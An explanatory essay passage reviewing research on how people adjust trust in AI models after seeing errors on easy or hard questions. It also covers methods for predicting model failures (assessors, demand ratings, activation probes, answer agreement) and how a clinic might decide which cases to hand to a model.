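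The participants didn't expect this. They lowered their estimate of a person's chance of success by 6.5 percentage points, and of ChatGPT's by 3.2, for every 10-point rise in a question's difficulty. They also lowered their estimates more after seeing ChatGPT miss an easy question than a hard one, and raised them more after seeing it solve a hard question than an easy one. ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date, but the finding concerns people's expectations, which may change more slowly than the models.

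People don't generalise from every answer a model gives. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked people how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, showed them its answer to another, and asked again. For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. The researchers then collected 18,972 responses across 79 kinds of task, concentrating on pairs that seemed likely to change people's estimates. They used these responses to train a small language model to predict when people would change their estimate. The predicted chance of a change averaged 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

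### Too much trust after a hard success

Inferring ability from hard questions can lead people to rely on a model for easy tasks that they would do better themselves. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with two sets of questions. People got 78% right on the easy set and 23% on the hard set, while the AI got 66% right on both. Participants made 60 practice choices between a person and the AI, saw whether each choice succeeded, and then decided who should answer ten new questions from each set. These are the results we would expect from three possible decisions:

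| Decision | Easy questions solved | Hard questions solved | Total out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People answer both sets | 7.8 | 2.3 | 10.1 |
| AI answers both sets | 6.6 | 6.6 | 13.2 |
| People answer the easy set, AI the hard set | 7.8 | 6.6 | 14.4 |

Even after extensive practice, 34% of participants chose the AI for both sets when it had a name and a human-like manner. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", only 15% did so, and the share who made the best choice rose from 55% to 73%. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

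Over-trust was the common mistake here, but using the AI for everything loses fewer correct answers (1.2) than refusing to use it at all (4.3). Dreyfuss and Raux also chose the success rates to make over-trust as likely as possible.

A stronger model can make this problem worse. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Users who understand the first model give it only arithmetic and get no wrong answers. If they see the second solve a multivariable calculus problem, they may trust it with all three subjects. With 100 questions in each subject, they would get 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones. They would be worse off than with the weaker model if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

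To look for this in real models, Vafa and colleagues scored how well people's predicted beliefs matched eight models' answers. If b is a person's belief that the model will be right, the person scores b when it is right and α(1 − b) when it is wrong. A larger α puts more weight on wrong answers, and corresponds to a user who needs more confidence before relying on the model. The researchers divide the total by the highest score possible for that model, so 1 is perfect:

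| Model | Relies above 50% confidence | Above 90% | Above 95% | Above 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 has the best score for users who tolerate errors and the worst of all eight models for the most cautious users. But the gaps in the last column are tiny, and the scores come from only 500 pairs of questions. At that level of caution, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the wrong answers. Their predicted belief in those answers was a little over 60% for both GPT-4 and Alpaca. The scaling also gives GPT-4 no credit for making fewer errors. The results suggest that a stronger model's errors were no easier to foresee, but they don't show that people would have been safer with Alpaca.

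In one example of misplaced trust, Llama 2 70B solved an economics problem about saving and spending, which made people more confident that it could work out a short sum, but it got the sum wrong.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in 2023) reports the best-known evidence from professional work, an experiment that tested GPT-4 with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Its "jagged frontier" separates tasks AI does well from tasks it does badly, though some tasks on either side look equally difficult to people. On 18 tasks inside the frontier, meaning tasks AI does well, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster than those without it.

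The researchers also chose one business problem outside the frontier, which required consultants to combine a spreadsheet with interview notes. Business Data Solutions' *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that 84.5% of consultants without AI solved it, compared with 70.6% of those given only AI and 60.0% of those given AI and an overview of how to write prompts. Basic training therefore didn't protect them. Dell’Acqua told MIT Sloan that people would "kind of switch off their brains" and follow the AI.

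Most unaided consultants could solve this problem, so it is close to an easy case. But the researchers chose this single task to make GPT-4 fail, so the study doesn't measure how often consultants meet such tasks. It also doesn't show that earlier successes on hard tasks caused the over-trust, since people may follow a fluent answer without having seen any earlier successes.

### Too little trust after a visible error

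People can also give up on a useful model after seeing it fail, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. The usual reference, a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, found that people avoided algorithms after seeing them err, even when avoiding them was a mistake. People also tend to penalise an algorithm more harshly than a human adviser for the same error.

Dreyfuss and Raux found that the kind of error matters too. They showed 905 current or expecting parents real conversations with Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and childcare. Every answer was useless, but some misunderstood the question in a more human way than others. For example, if a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install one is a more reasonable mistake than advice on baby food.

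Afterwards, 49% of parents who had seen reasonable errors chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% of those who had seen unreasonable ones. Only about 15 people (3.3%) in the first group and about six (1.3%) in the second went on to use it. Most of Dewey's answers are highly useful, so some parents probably rejected a good tool. The experiment varied how strange the wrong answers were, not how easy the questions were, but strange answers and failures on easy questions both seem unlike a person's mistakes.

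*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment that directly tested the effect of difficulty with 577 US adults. Participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, from simple chains of three boxes to larger diagrams with a branch. The tool failed on one, three or five. Half of the participants saw it fail on the simplest diagrams, and the other half saw it fail on the most complex.

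Participants then looked at new diagrams and bid for the chance to use the tool on each one. If it produced the right diagram from their written instructions, they won $0.50. The computer drew a random price, and participants paid that price, not their bid, if they had bid at least that much. Under this rule, it makes sense to bid what the chance is really worth, so a bid of $0.25 implies about a 50% expected chance of success. The table shows how bids changed with the number of errors:

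| Errors seen in ten tasks | Success rate seen | Average bid | Success rate implied by the bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | $0.27 | 54% |
| 3 | 70% | $0.24 | 48% |
| 5 | 50% | $0.21 | 42% |

Participants bid less when the tool had made more errors, as the researchers expected. The implied success rates in the last column are well below the rates participants had seen, especially when the tool had failed only once. This looks like under-trust, but participants may also have disliked the risk or doubted their own instructions.

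The difficulty of the failed tasks did not significantly affect participants' bids. The average bid was $0.23 after errors on easy tasks and $0.25 after errors on hard ones (p = 0.16). The true difference could still be three or four cents, which would be large compared with the six-cent gap between bids after one error and bids after five. The difference also didn't grow when participants saw several errors.

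Averaging may have hidden some learning. Someone who noticed that the tool failed on simple diagrams should have bid less for simple ones and more for complex ones. The new diagrams included both, so the two changes could have cancelled out in the average.

Errors on easy tasks lowered how useful participants said they expected AI to be slightly more than errors on hard tasks did. The reported p-value of 0.036 came from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.07. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid less after five easy-task errors than after five hard-task errors. People who followed AI more closely showed no such difference, perhaps because they already expected odd failures.

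Earlier studies found that people rate a model as less accurate if its errors are on tasks described as easy. Together with the new result, this suggests that easy-case errors affect what people believe about a model more than whether they use it.

### Errors that people can learn

Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept a strange pattern of errors if they can identify it. In their experiment, a tool that failed only on the simplest diagrams was as predictable as one that failed only on the most complex ones.

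In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied this kind of learning with a game. Workers decided whether objects on an assembly line were defective, with advice from an AI system called Marvin. Accepting correct advice earned them 4 cents, and accepting wrong advice cost them 16 cents. They could also have the computer find the right answer, which earned nothing. Accepting the advice therefore paid only if Marvin was right more than 80% of the time.

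Marvin's errors followed a hidden rule. In one version, it was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. One worker first learned to distrust small red circles, then small blue ones, and eventually realised that colour didn't matter. Workers earned less when the rule had more parts, such as "red squares or small circles", and generally earned less when the objects had more features.

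Bansal and colleagues also made the rule less reliable. Workers still improved with practice when Marvin was wrong about only 70% or 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and right about all the others. When it was wrong about 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of the others, the share of workers making the best decision stayed near 50%.

The payments may explain part of this failure. When Marvin was always right about objects outside the rule, workers earned 4 cents each time they accepted its advice. With 15% errors, the average fell to 1 cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), so workers had much less reason to learn when to accept it. The groups were also small, with 25 workers per condition before the researchers removed the lowest-scoring quarter.

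The game had no easy or hard objects, so it can't show how people react to errors on easy cases. It does show that two systems with the same accuracy can be very different to work with. A user could learn where model A errs, but no amount of practice at judging difficulty would help them predict model B's errors.

An update can also make what people have learned about a model out of date. Related work by the same group found that a more accurate update can make human-AI teams perform worse if it introduces errors where users had learned to trust the old system.

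### Checking answers to easy questions

People supervising an AI can accept its errors even on cases they find easy. In Vicente and Matute's *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (2026), participants classified tissue samples for a fictitious disease by whether dark or light cells were more common, which people do well on their own. An AI adviser that repeatedly made the same type of mistake still led them to make errors. The researchers' previous work found that people kept making these mistakes after the advice stopped.

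Warnings helped, and telling participants that the AI was wrong 20% of the time worked better than telling them it was right 80% of the time. But in the third experiment, people who got AI advice with a warning still made more errors than people who worked without AI. None of the participants were treating real patients, and those in the first experiment were students, so doctors might be more careful.

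Doctors did better in a small simulation by Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*. Twenty-two general practitioners diagnosed lung conditions with advice from a conversational AI system. They were right 97.5% of the time when the system was more reliable (about 11 errors in 440 cases) and 95.5% of the time when it made more mistakes (about 20 in 440). They had up to 90 seconds with each patient's records before seeing the AI's diagnosis, which may have helped them resist bad advice, but the study didn't test the reverse order.

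People often do little to check AI answers unless something makes them. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes experiments in which about 500 people, half of them using AI, answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. Most users rarely sent ChatGPT more than one prompt per question. PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* covers research in which people working with AI scored lower than the AI alone. In the same task, they sometimes accepted wrong advice and sometimes overrode correct advice.

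### Do scattered errors undermine trust, and should they?

The evidence only partly supports the claim that scattered errors undermine people's trust in practice. Visible errors make people less willing to use a model, and errors on easy cases can lower their opinion of it further. But Anthis and colleagues found no clear extra effect of easy-case errors on use, and many people follow wrong advice on tasks they could do themselves. None of these experiments compared model A with model B directly. Anthis and colleagues expect that errors with no visible pattern would reduce reliance more than errors on easy tasks do, but this has not been tested. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI errors.

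The claim is stronger as advice. Suppose a clinic knows that a model scores 95% on the test from the first section, but thinks it equally likely to be model A or model B. One more result should change its view as follows:

| Result | Chance with model A | Chance with model B | Updated chance that it is model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error at level 1 (easiest) | 0% | 5% | 100% |
| Success at level 1 | 100% | 95% | 49% |
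| Error at level 5 (hardest) | 22.5% | 5% | 18% |
| Success at level 5 | 77.5% | 95% | 55% |

If the rates are exact, a single easy-case error shows that the clinic doesn't have model A. The clinic should now expect errors in 5% of its mostly easy cases, up from about 2.7% when it was unsure which model it had. Its estimate of the model's accuracy on the original test should stay at 95%, because both models have that accuracy. If model A actually had a 0.5% error rate at level 1, the chance that the clinic has the other model would be 91% after the error. Dreyfuss and Raux are right that an easy failure needn't mean poor overall performance, but it can be a good reason to trust the model less on easy cases.

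If the model succeeds on a case at the hardest level, it is slightly more likely to be model B. The clinic already knows the overall accuracy, so a model that does better on hard cases must make more errors on easy ones. People who see a model succeed on a hard case usually conclude the opposite, that it is less likely to be model B.

How much the pattern matters depends on the cost of an error. Suppose that a user earns 4 cents for each correct answer they accept, as in Bansal and colleagues' game, and nothing for cases they handle themselves. These are their earnings on the 1,000 test cases:

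| User's policy | Cost of a wrong answer | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the error rates and accepts only where it pays | $0.16 | $31.00 | $30.00 | $30.00 |
| Knows the error rates and accepts only where it pays | $1.00 | $26.80 | $0.00 | $5.60 |
| Assumes easy cases are safe and accepts levels 1 to 3 | $1.00 | $24.00 | −$7.20 | −$5.12 |

When errors cost little, scattered errors are hardly a reason to avoid a model that is right 95% of the time. When errors are expensive, a user who knows model B's error rates should stop relying on it altogether, because it isn't safe enough at any difficulty level. Users who keep trusting its answers to easy questions lose money.

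## Can failures be made predictable without monotonicity?

A user who relies on model B when errors are expensive loses money because they can't tell which of its answers are wrong. This suggests an objection to treating weak monotonicity as a goal. Users need to know where a model will fail, but any reliable signal is enough, even one unrelated to human difficulty. If a model misreads every X-ray from one brand of scanner, a hospital can avoid using it on those X-rays, even if a doctor would find them easy to read.

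Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument in *PredictaBoard* by comparing two self-driving systems. The first always detects pedestrians by day but often fails at night, so a person can take over after dark. The second makes fewer errors overall, but they are random, so the driver never knows when to intervene. The researchers consider the first system safer.

Driving at night is harder for people too, so this example doesn't fully separate predictability from human difficulty, but model C can. Suppose all 50 of its errors on the 1,000-case test are among 60 questions about which of two events happened second, and these questions occur at every difficulty level. If a filter recognised these questions and sent all 60 to a person, model C would make no errors on the other 940. To remove all of model A's errors by difficulty, we would have to send a person all 400 questions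 at levels 4 and 5. Model C violates weak monotonicity, but with the right filter it would need much less human help than model A.

The objection is therefore right in principle. Whether it helps in practice depends on how well the available signals work, especially on unfamiliar cases.

### Predicting errors from the question

An assessor is a separate predictor that estimates whether a model will succeed on an item, without using the model's answer. Each assessor is specific to one model, whereas the difficulty estimators of Martínez-Plumed and colleagues give an item the same difficulty for every system. An assessor also has to work without the answer key, which the German M2 rescue protocol used to decide when to call a second model.

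PredictaBoard is a benchmark that scores a language model and an assessor as a pair:

1. Run the model on a set of questions and record which ones it gets right.
2. Train the assessor on some of these questions and results.
3. Have the assessor estimate the model's chance of success on the remaining questions.
4. Reject every question below a chosen estimate, and measure the model's accuracy on the rest.
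5. Repeat this for many cut-offs, and plot accuracy against the share of questions rejected.

The result is called an accuracy-rejection curve. The main score is the share of questions the model and assessor together can accept while keeping errors below a stated tolerance. Scoring the assessor alone wouldn't work, because it could get a perfect score by always predicting failure for a model that always fails.

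Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right, and an assessor sorts the questions into five groups:

| Assessor's estimate | Questions | Errors | Accepted if we stop here | Error rate among accepted questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 95% | 200 | 4 | 200 | 2.0% |
| 90–95% | 200 | 16 | 400 | 5.0% |
| 80–90% | 200 | 30 | 600 | 8.3% |
| 60–80% | 200 | 60 | 800 | 13.8% |
| Below 60% | 200 | 90 | 1,000 | 20.0% |

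A user who tolerates 5% errors can accept the answers to 400 questions, and one who tolerates 10% can accept 600. With these groups, a user who tolerates only 1% can't accept any. If the assessor's estimates were unrelated to the model's errors, about 20% of accepted answers would be wrong at every cut-off.

Pacchiardi and colleagues tested 12 simple assessors on each of 41 language models, using questions from MMLU-Pro. The assessors converted the text of each question into numbers and used patterns in them to predict whether the model would fail. One measure of their success was the AUROC, the chance that an assessor gives a higher estimated probability of success to a random question the model solved than to a random one it missed. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect assessor scores 1. Most pairs of model and assessor scored close to 0.5, and only a few came near 0.7.

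The best pairs could accept many questions at a tolerance of 20%, but the best model was already right 75% of the time, so that tolerance isn't demanding. The share of questions accepted fell sharply at 10% and was close to zero for every pair below 5%. Results were worse still when assessors trained on MMLU-Pro predicted performance on BIG-Bench Hard, a different collection of reasoning tasks.

These assessors were meant as starting points for other researchers to improve on, so the results don't show the best an assessor can do. Developers could also train models to be easier to predict. The ConsisEval experiment with hard training problems suggests training can make a model's successes more orderly.

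### Rating what each question demands

An assessor that learns which words go with failure may be of little use on questions that use different words. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, tried to predict errors from what a question requires. Their method, ADeLe, rates each question on 18 scales, including logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences and the amount of work involved. Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or more", and a written rubric describes every level. GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks.

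A model's ability score on each scale is the demand level at which it would succeed about half the time. Suppose a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question's demands on those scales are 0, 4, 1 and 0. We should expect the model to fail because its second ability is too low for the question. A single difficulty rating would not show which ability was too low.

For the actual predictions, the researchers trained an assessor on the ratings, together with a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. They compared it with two assessors that used the question's text. One averaged numerical representations of the words, and the other was a fine-tuned language model. These are the average AUROCs across 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones:

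| Assessor | New questions from familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks | Unfamiliar benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Word averages | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

The demand ratings did no better than the fine-tuned model on familiar tasks, but they did better on unfamiliar ones. On unfamiliar benchmarks, the word averages did slightly worse than guessing.

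The text-based assessors did much better on familiar tasks here than in PredictaBoard. This may be partly because the 20 benchmarks differ in difficulty, so an assessor can score well by recognising which benchmark a question comes from. This doesn't help within a single benchmark or on an unfamiliar one.

AUROC doesn't directly show how many questions a user could accept. We can make a rough estimate for OpenAI's o1, which got 84.3% of the questions right, by assuming that the assessor's scores for solved and missed questions form two bell curves of equal width:

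| Questions | AUROC for o1 | Share accepted with 5% errors | Share accepted with 1% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 0.85 | 67% | 18% |
| Unfamiliar tasks | 0.81 | 55% | 8% |
| Unfamiliar benchmarks | 0.71 | 21% | less than 0.1% |

The exact values in the 1% column aren't reliable because they depend heavily on the shape of the curves, but they show how a moderate drop in AUROC can eliminate almost all the questions that a cautious user could accept. A user who didn't notice that the questions had become unfamiliar would keep the old cut-off and accept more errors than they intended.

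Prediction accuracy fell most for reasoning models like o1 on unfamiliar benchmarks, while the AUROC for GPT-4o fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. The researchers attribute the declines mainly to gaps in their data, including a shortage of questions hard enough to challenge the best models. In a 2026 post, the ADeLe Team acknowledges that the first version predates much more powerful models and agents, so we don't know how well it would predict their errors.

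### Reading the model before it answers

Some predictors use a language model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it reads a question. A linear probe calculates a weighted sum of these numbers, with weights chosen to separate questions the model will answer correctly from those it will get wrong. The probe can make this prediction before the model writes anything.

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, compared such probes with two simple baselines, one based on the words in the question and the other only on its length. These are the results on mathematics problems:

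| Model | Accuracy | Probe (AUROC) | Words | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 72.4% | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 80.9% | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 52.5% | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

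The Qwen results use one answer per problem, while the GPT-OSS results use a majority vote over five. The probe beat the word baseline by 0.05 to 0.20 AUROC, but for Qwen2.5-1.5B, question length alone was a better predictor than the probe. Each AUROC is an average over three benchmarks, one of which has only 30 problems, so small differences may not mean much.

A model's predictability depends on the predictor as well as the model. As GPT-OSS-20B reasoned more, it became more accurate but harder for the probe to predict. With that probe, by the same bell-curve calculation as before, a user who tolerates 5% errors could accept about 55% of the answers at low reasoning but only 47% at high reasoning. A more flexible probe, a small neural network, reached 0.76 at high reasoning, which would raise the accepted share to about 82%.

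Lugoloobi and colleagues also compared the probes with human difficulty, using questions from a US school mathematics competition that were rated by how students had done. Probes trained to predict these ratings reached rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, compared with only 0.40 to 0.64 for probes trained to predict the model's own success rate. Yet the success-rate probes were more useful than the student ratings for predicting GPT-OSS-20B's failures at every reasoning level. GPT-OSS-20B also wrote longer solutions to problems that students found hard, even when it could solve them reliably, so a long solution isn't a good warning of an error.

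Lugoloobi and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for the objection, because they show that a signal from the model can predict its errors better than difficulty for humans does. But they didn't test whether a probe trained on one subject works in another.

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues did test this in *No Answer Needed* (2025), using six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They trained probes on trivia questions, then tried them on questions about cities, Olympic medals and the birth years of notable people. The probes transferred to all three better than text-based assessors or the models' stated confidence did, and they also worked on simple sums. A text-based assessor was slightly better on new trivia questions, so the best predictor on familiar data was again not the best on unfamiliar data.

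On GSM8K's arithmetic word problems, however, the probes performed close to chance. More training questions didn't help, so the cause doesn't seem to be a shortage of data. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that models represent the ability to recall facts and the ability to reason through problems in different ways. A hospital that tested a probe on factual questions therefore couldn't assume it would work on dosage calculations. The hospital would also need access to the model's activations, which companies generally don't provide for closed models.

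### Using the model's own confidence

It would be simpler if the model flagged answers that might be wrong. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* tests whether a model's confidence makes sense, using the two-step questions described in the first section. For example, a model should be at least as confident in its answer to "What is the capital of Mexico?" as in its answer to "What is the capital of the country where Frida Kahlo was born?"

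The main test measured the confidence of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model in three ways: asking the model for a number, calculating the probability it gave to its answer being true, and checking how many of 16 answers to the same question agreed. Confidence based on agreement was lower on the shorter version for 31% of the questions, compared with 4.9% for the other two methods.

The other two methods nearly always gave extreme values, mostly close to 100%, which made violations unlikely, so the lower figure doesn't indicate better judgement. A model that reported 100% confidence in everything would have no violations, just as model B satisfies weak monotonicity without giving users any warning. On a separate set of factual questions, agreement distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.56 and 0.60 for the other methods.

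Some of the 31% may also be noise. If 80% of a model's answers would agree on both versions in the long run, sampling only 16 answers to each would produce an apparent violation about 41% of the time. The test is more useful for finding incoherent confidence than for certifying a model as safe, because a model can be coherently confident in a wrong answer.

### Scoring the predictability of agents

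Warnings matter even more when an AI agent can delete a file or make a purchase before anyone checks its work. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, evaluated agents based on 15 models on two benchmarks. They scored predictability separately from consistency, robustness and safety, and defined it as how well an agent's confidence matches its results. Their main score is:

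Predictability = 1 − (1/T) × Σ(cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here T is the number of tasks, cᵢ is the agent's confidence on task i, and yᵢ is 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails. The best possible score is 1.

The researchers intend their measures to be independent of accuracy, but this one isn't entirely. Consider two agents:

| Agent | Confidence | Success rate | Predictability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | 90% on every task | 90% | 0.91 |
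| K | 90% on half the tasks, 10% on the rest | 90% on the first half, 10% on the rest | 0.91 |

Agent J gives no indication of which tasks it will fail, while K separates its successes from its failures well. They get the same score because J fails less often. Someone who tolerates 10% errors can accept all of J's work but only half of K's, so J is more useful to them. Readers therefore need to consider the score alongside accuracy and the AUROC that Rabanser and colleagues include separately.

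They found that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, despite large gains in capability, and named predictability as one of the two areas that most need research. The framework tests agents under unfamiliar conditions, such as reworded instructions and failed tools, but these tests measure how much accuracy falls, not whether the agent's confidence falls with it. Users would need that drop in confidence as a warning.

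A later survey, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), warns that the mix of easy and hard tasks in a test can change how agents rank and whether people decide to deploy them. An agent's predictability score on a test with many hard tasks may therefore be a poor guide to how predictable the agent will be in ordinary use.

### Which signals could a clinic use?

The studies used different models and questions, so their results aren't directly comparable, but they give a rough picture:

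| Signal | Familiar questions | Unfamiliar questions | Could a clinician follow the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the question (PredictaBoard) | AUROC mostly near 0.5 | Worse | No |
| Demand ratings | AUROC 0.84 | AUROC 0.75 on new benchmarks | The ratings, but not how the assessor combines them |
| Activations | AUROC 0.64 to 0.84 in mathematics | Useful for facts, near chance on word problems | No |
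| Agreement between answers | AUROC 0.83 on factual questions | Not tested separately | Yes |
| Human difficulty | Removes few errors on medical exams | Depends on the model | Yes |

Agreement between answers is the easiest signal to explain, but it requires running the model many times, and it can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. The last column is a judgement because none of these studies asked clinicians to use the signals.

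Human difficulty is easy to understand but can be a weak filter. In the German medical exams, referring the text questions that most students missed would lower Gemini 3.1 Pro's error rate only from 0.76% on all text questions to 0.70% on the rest. This evidence supports the objection that human difficulty is a poor way to find this model's errors. But the machine predictors haven't been shown to do better at such low error rates, where there are few errors to learn from. Gemini meets a 1% error tolerance on these exams without any filter.

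Human difficulty does provide something that a prediction of the model's errors can't, which is a sign of whether referring a case to a doctor would help. Suppose an assessor finds two groups of 100 cases in which the model has a 20% error rate:

| Group | Doctor's error rate | Errors if the model decides | Errors if the doctor decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for doctors | 2% | 20 | 2 |
| Hard for doctors | 40% | 20 | 40 |

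The assessor would treat both groups the same, although referral removes 18 errors in one and adds 20 in the other. The clinic could train a second program to predict doctors' errors, but that program would be estimating how difficult cases are for humans.

A readable measure also lets people notice when the rule has gone wrong. If a clinic's rule is that the model handles only simple fractures, a doctor who finds a complicated one in the model's queue can see the mistake. If an assessor accepts a case with an estimate of 96%, the doctor has no obvious way to check that estimate. An assessor can also confidently accept an easy case that the model gets wrong and any doctor would get right. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that assessors could lead people to rely too much on the answers they accept. In the earlier example with a 5% tolerance, 20 of the 400 accepted answers are wrong, and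 people who stop checking accepted answers will miss all 20.

Another problem is that an assessor learns the errors of one model, so it needs new results and probably retraining when the model changes. But a fracture that doctors find easy remains easy for them after an update. The clinic would still have to check that the new model handles such fractures well, but it could reuse the difficulty levels, and staff would have to learn a new rule only if the results had changed.

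A clinic could combine the two kinds of signal by letting the model decide only when a case is in a group that doctors recognise as easy, the model's measured error rate on that group is very low, and an assessor finds no specific reason to expect a failure. The assessor could catch some of the scattered errors that human difficulty doesn't predict, and the doctors would still understand which cases they had handed over. Each extra condition leaves fewer cases for the model to handle, so the clinic would have to test whether the errors it avoids are worth the extra work.
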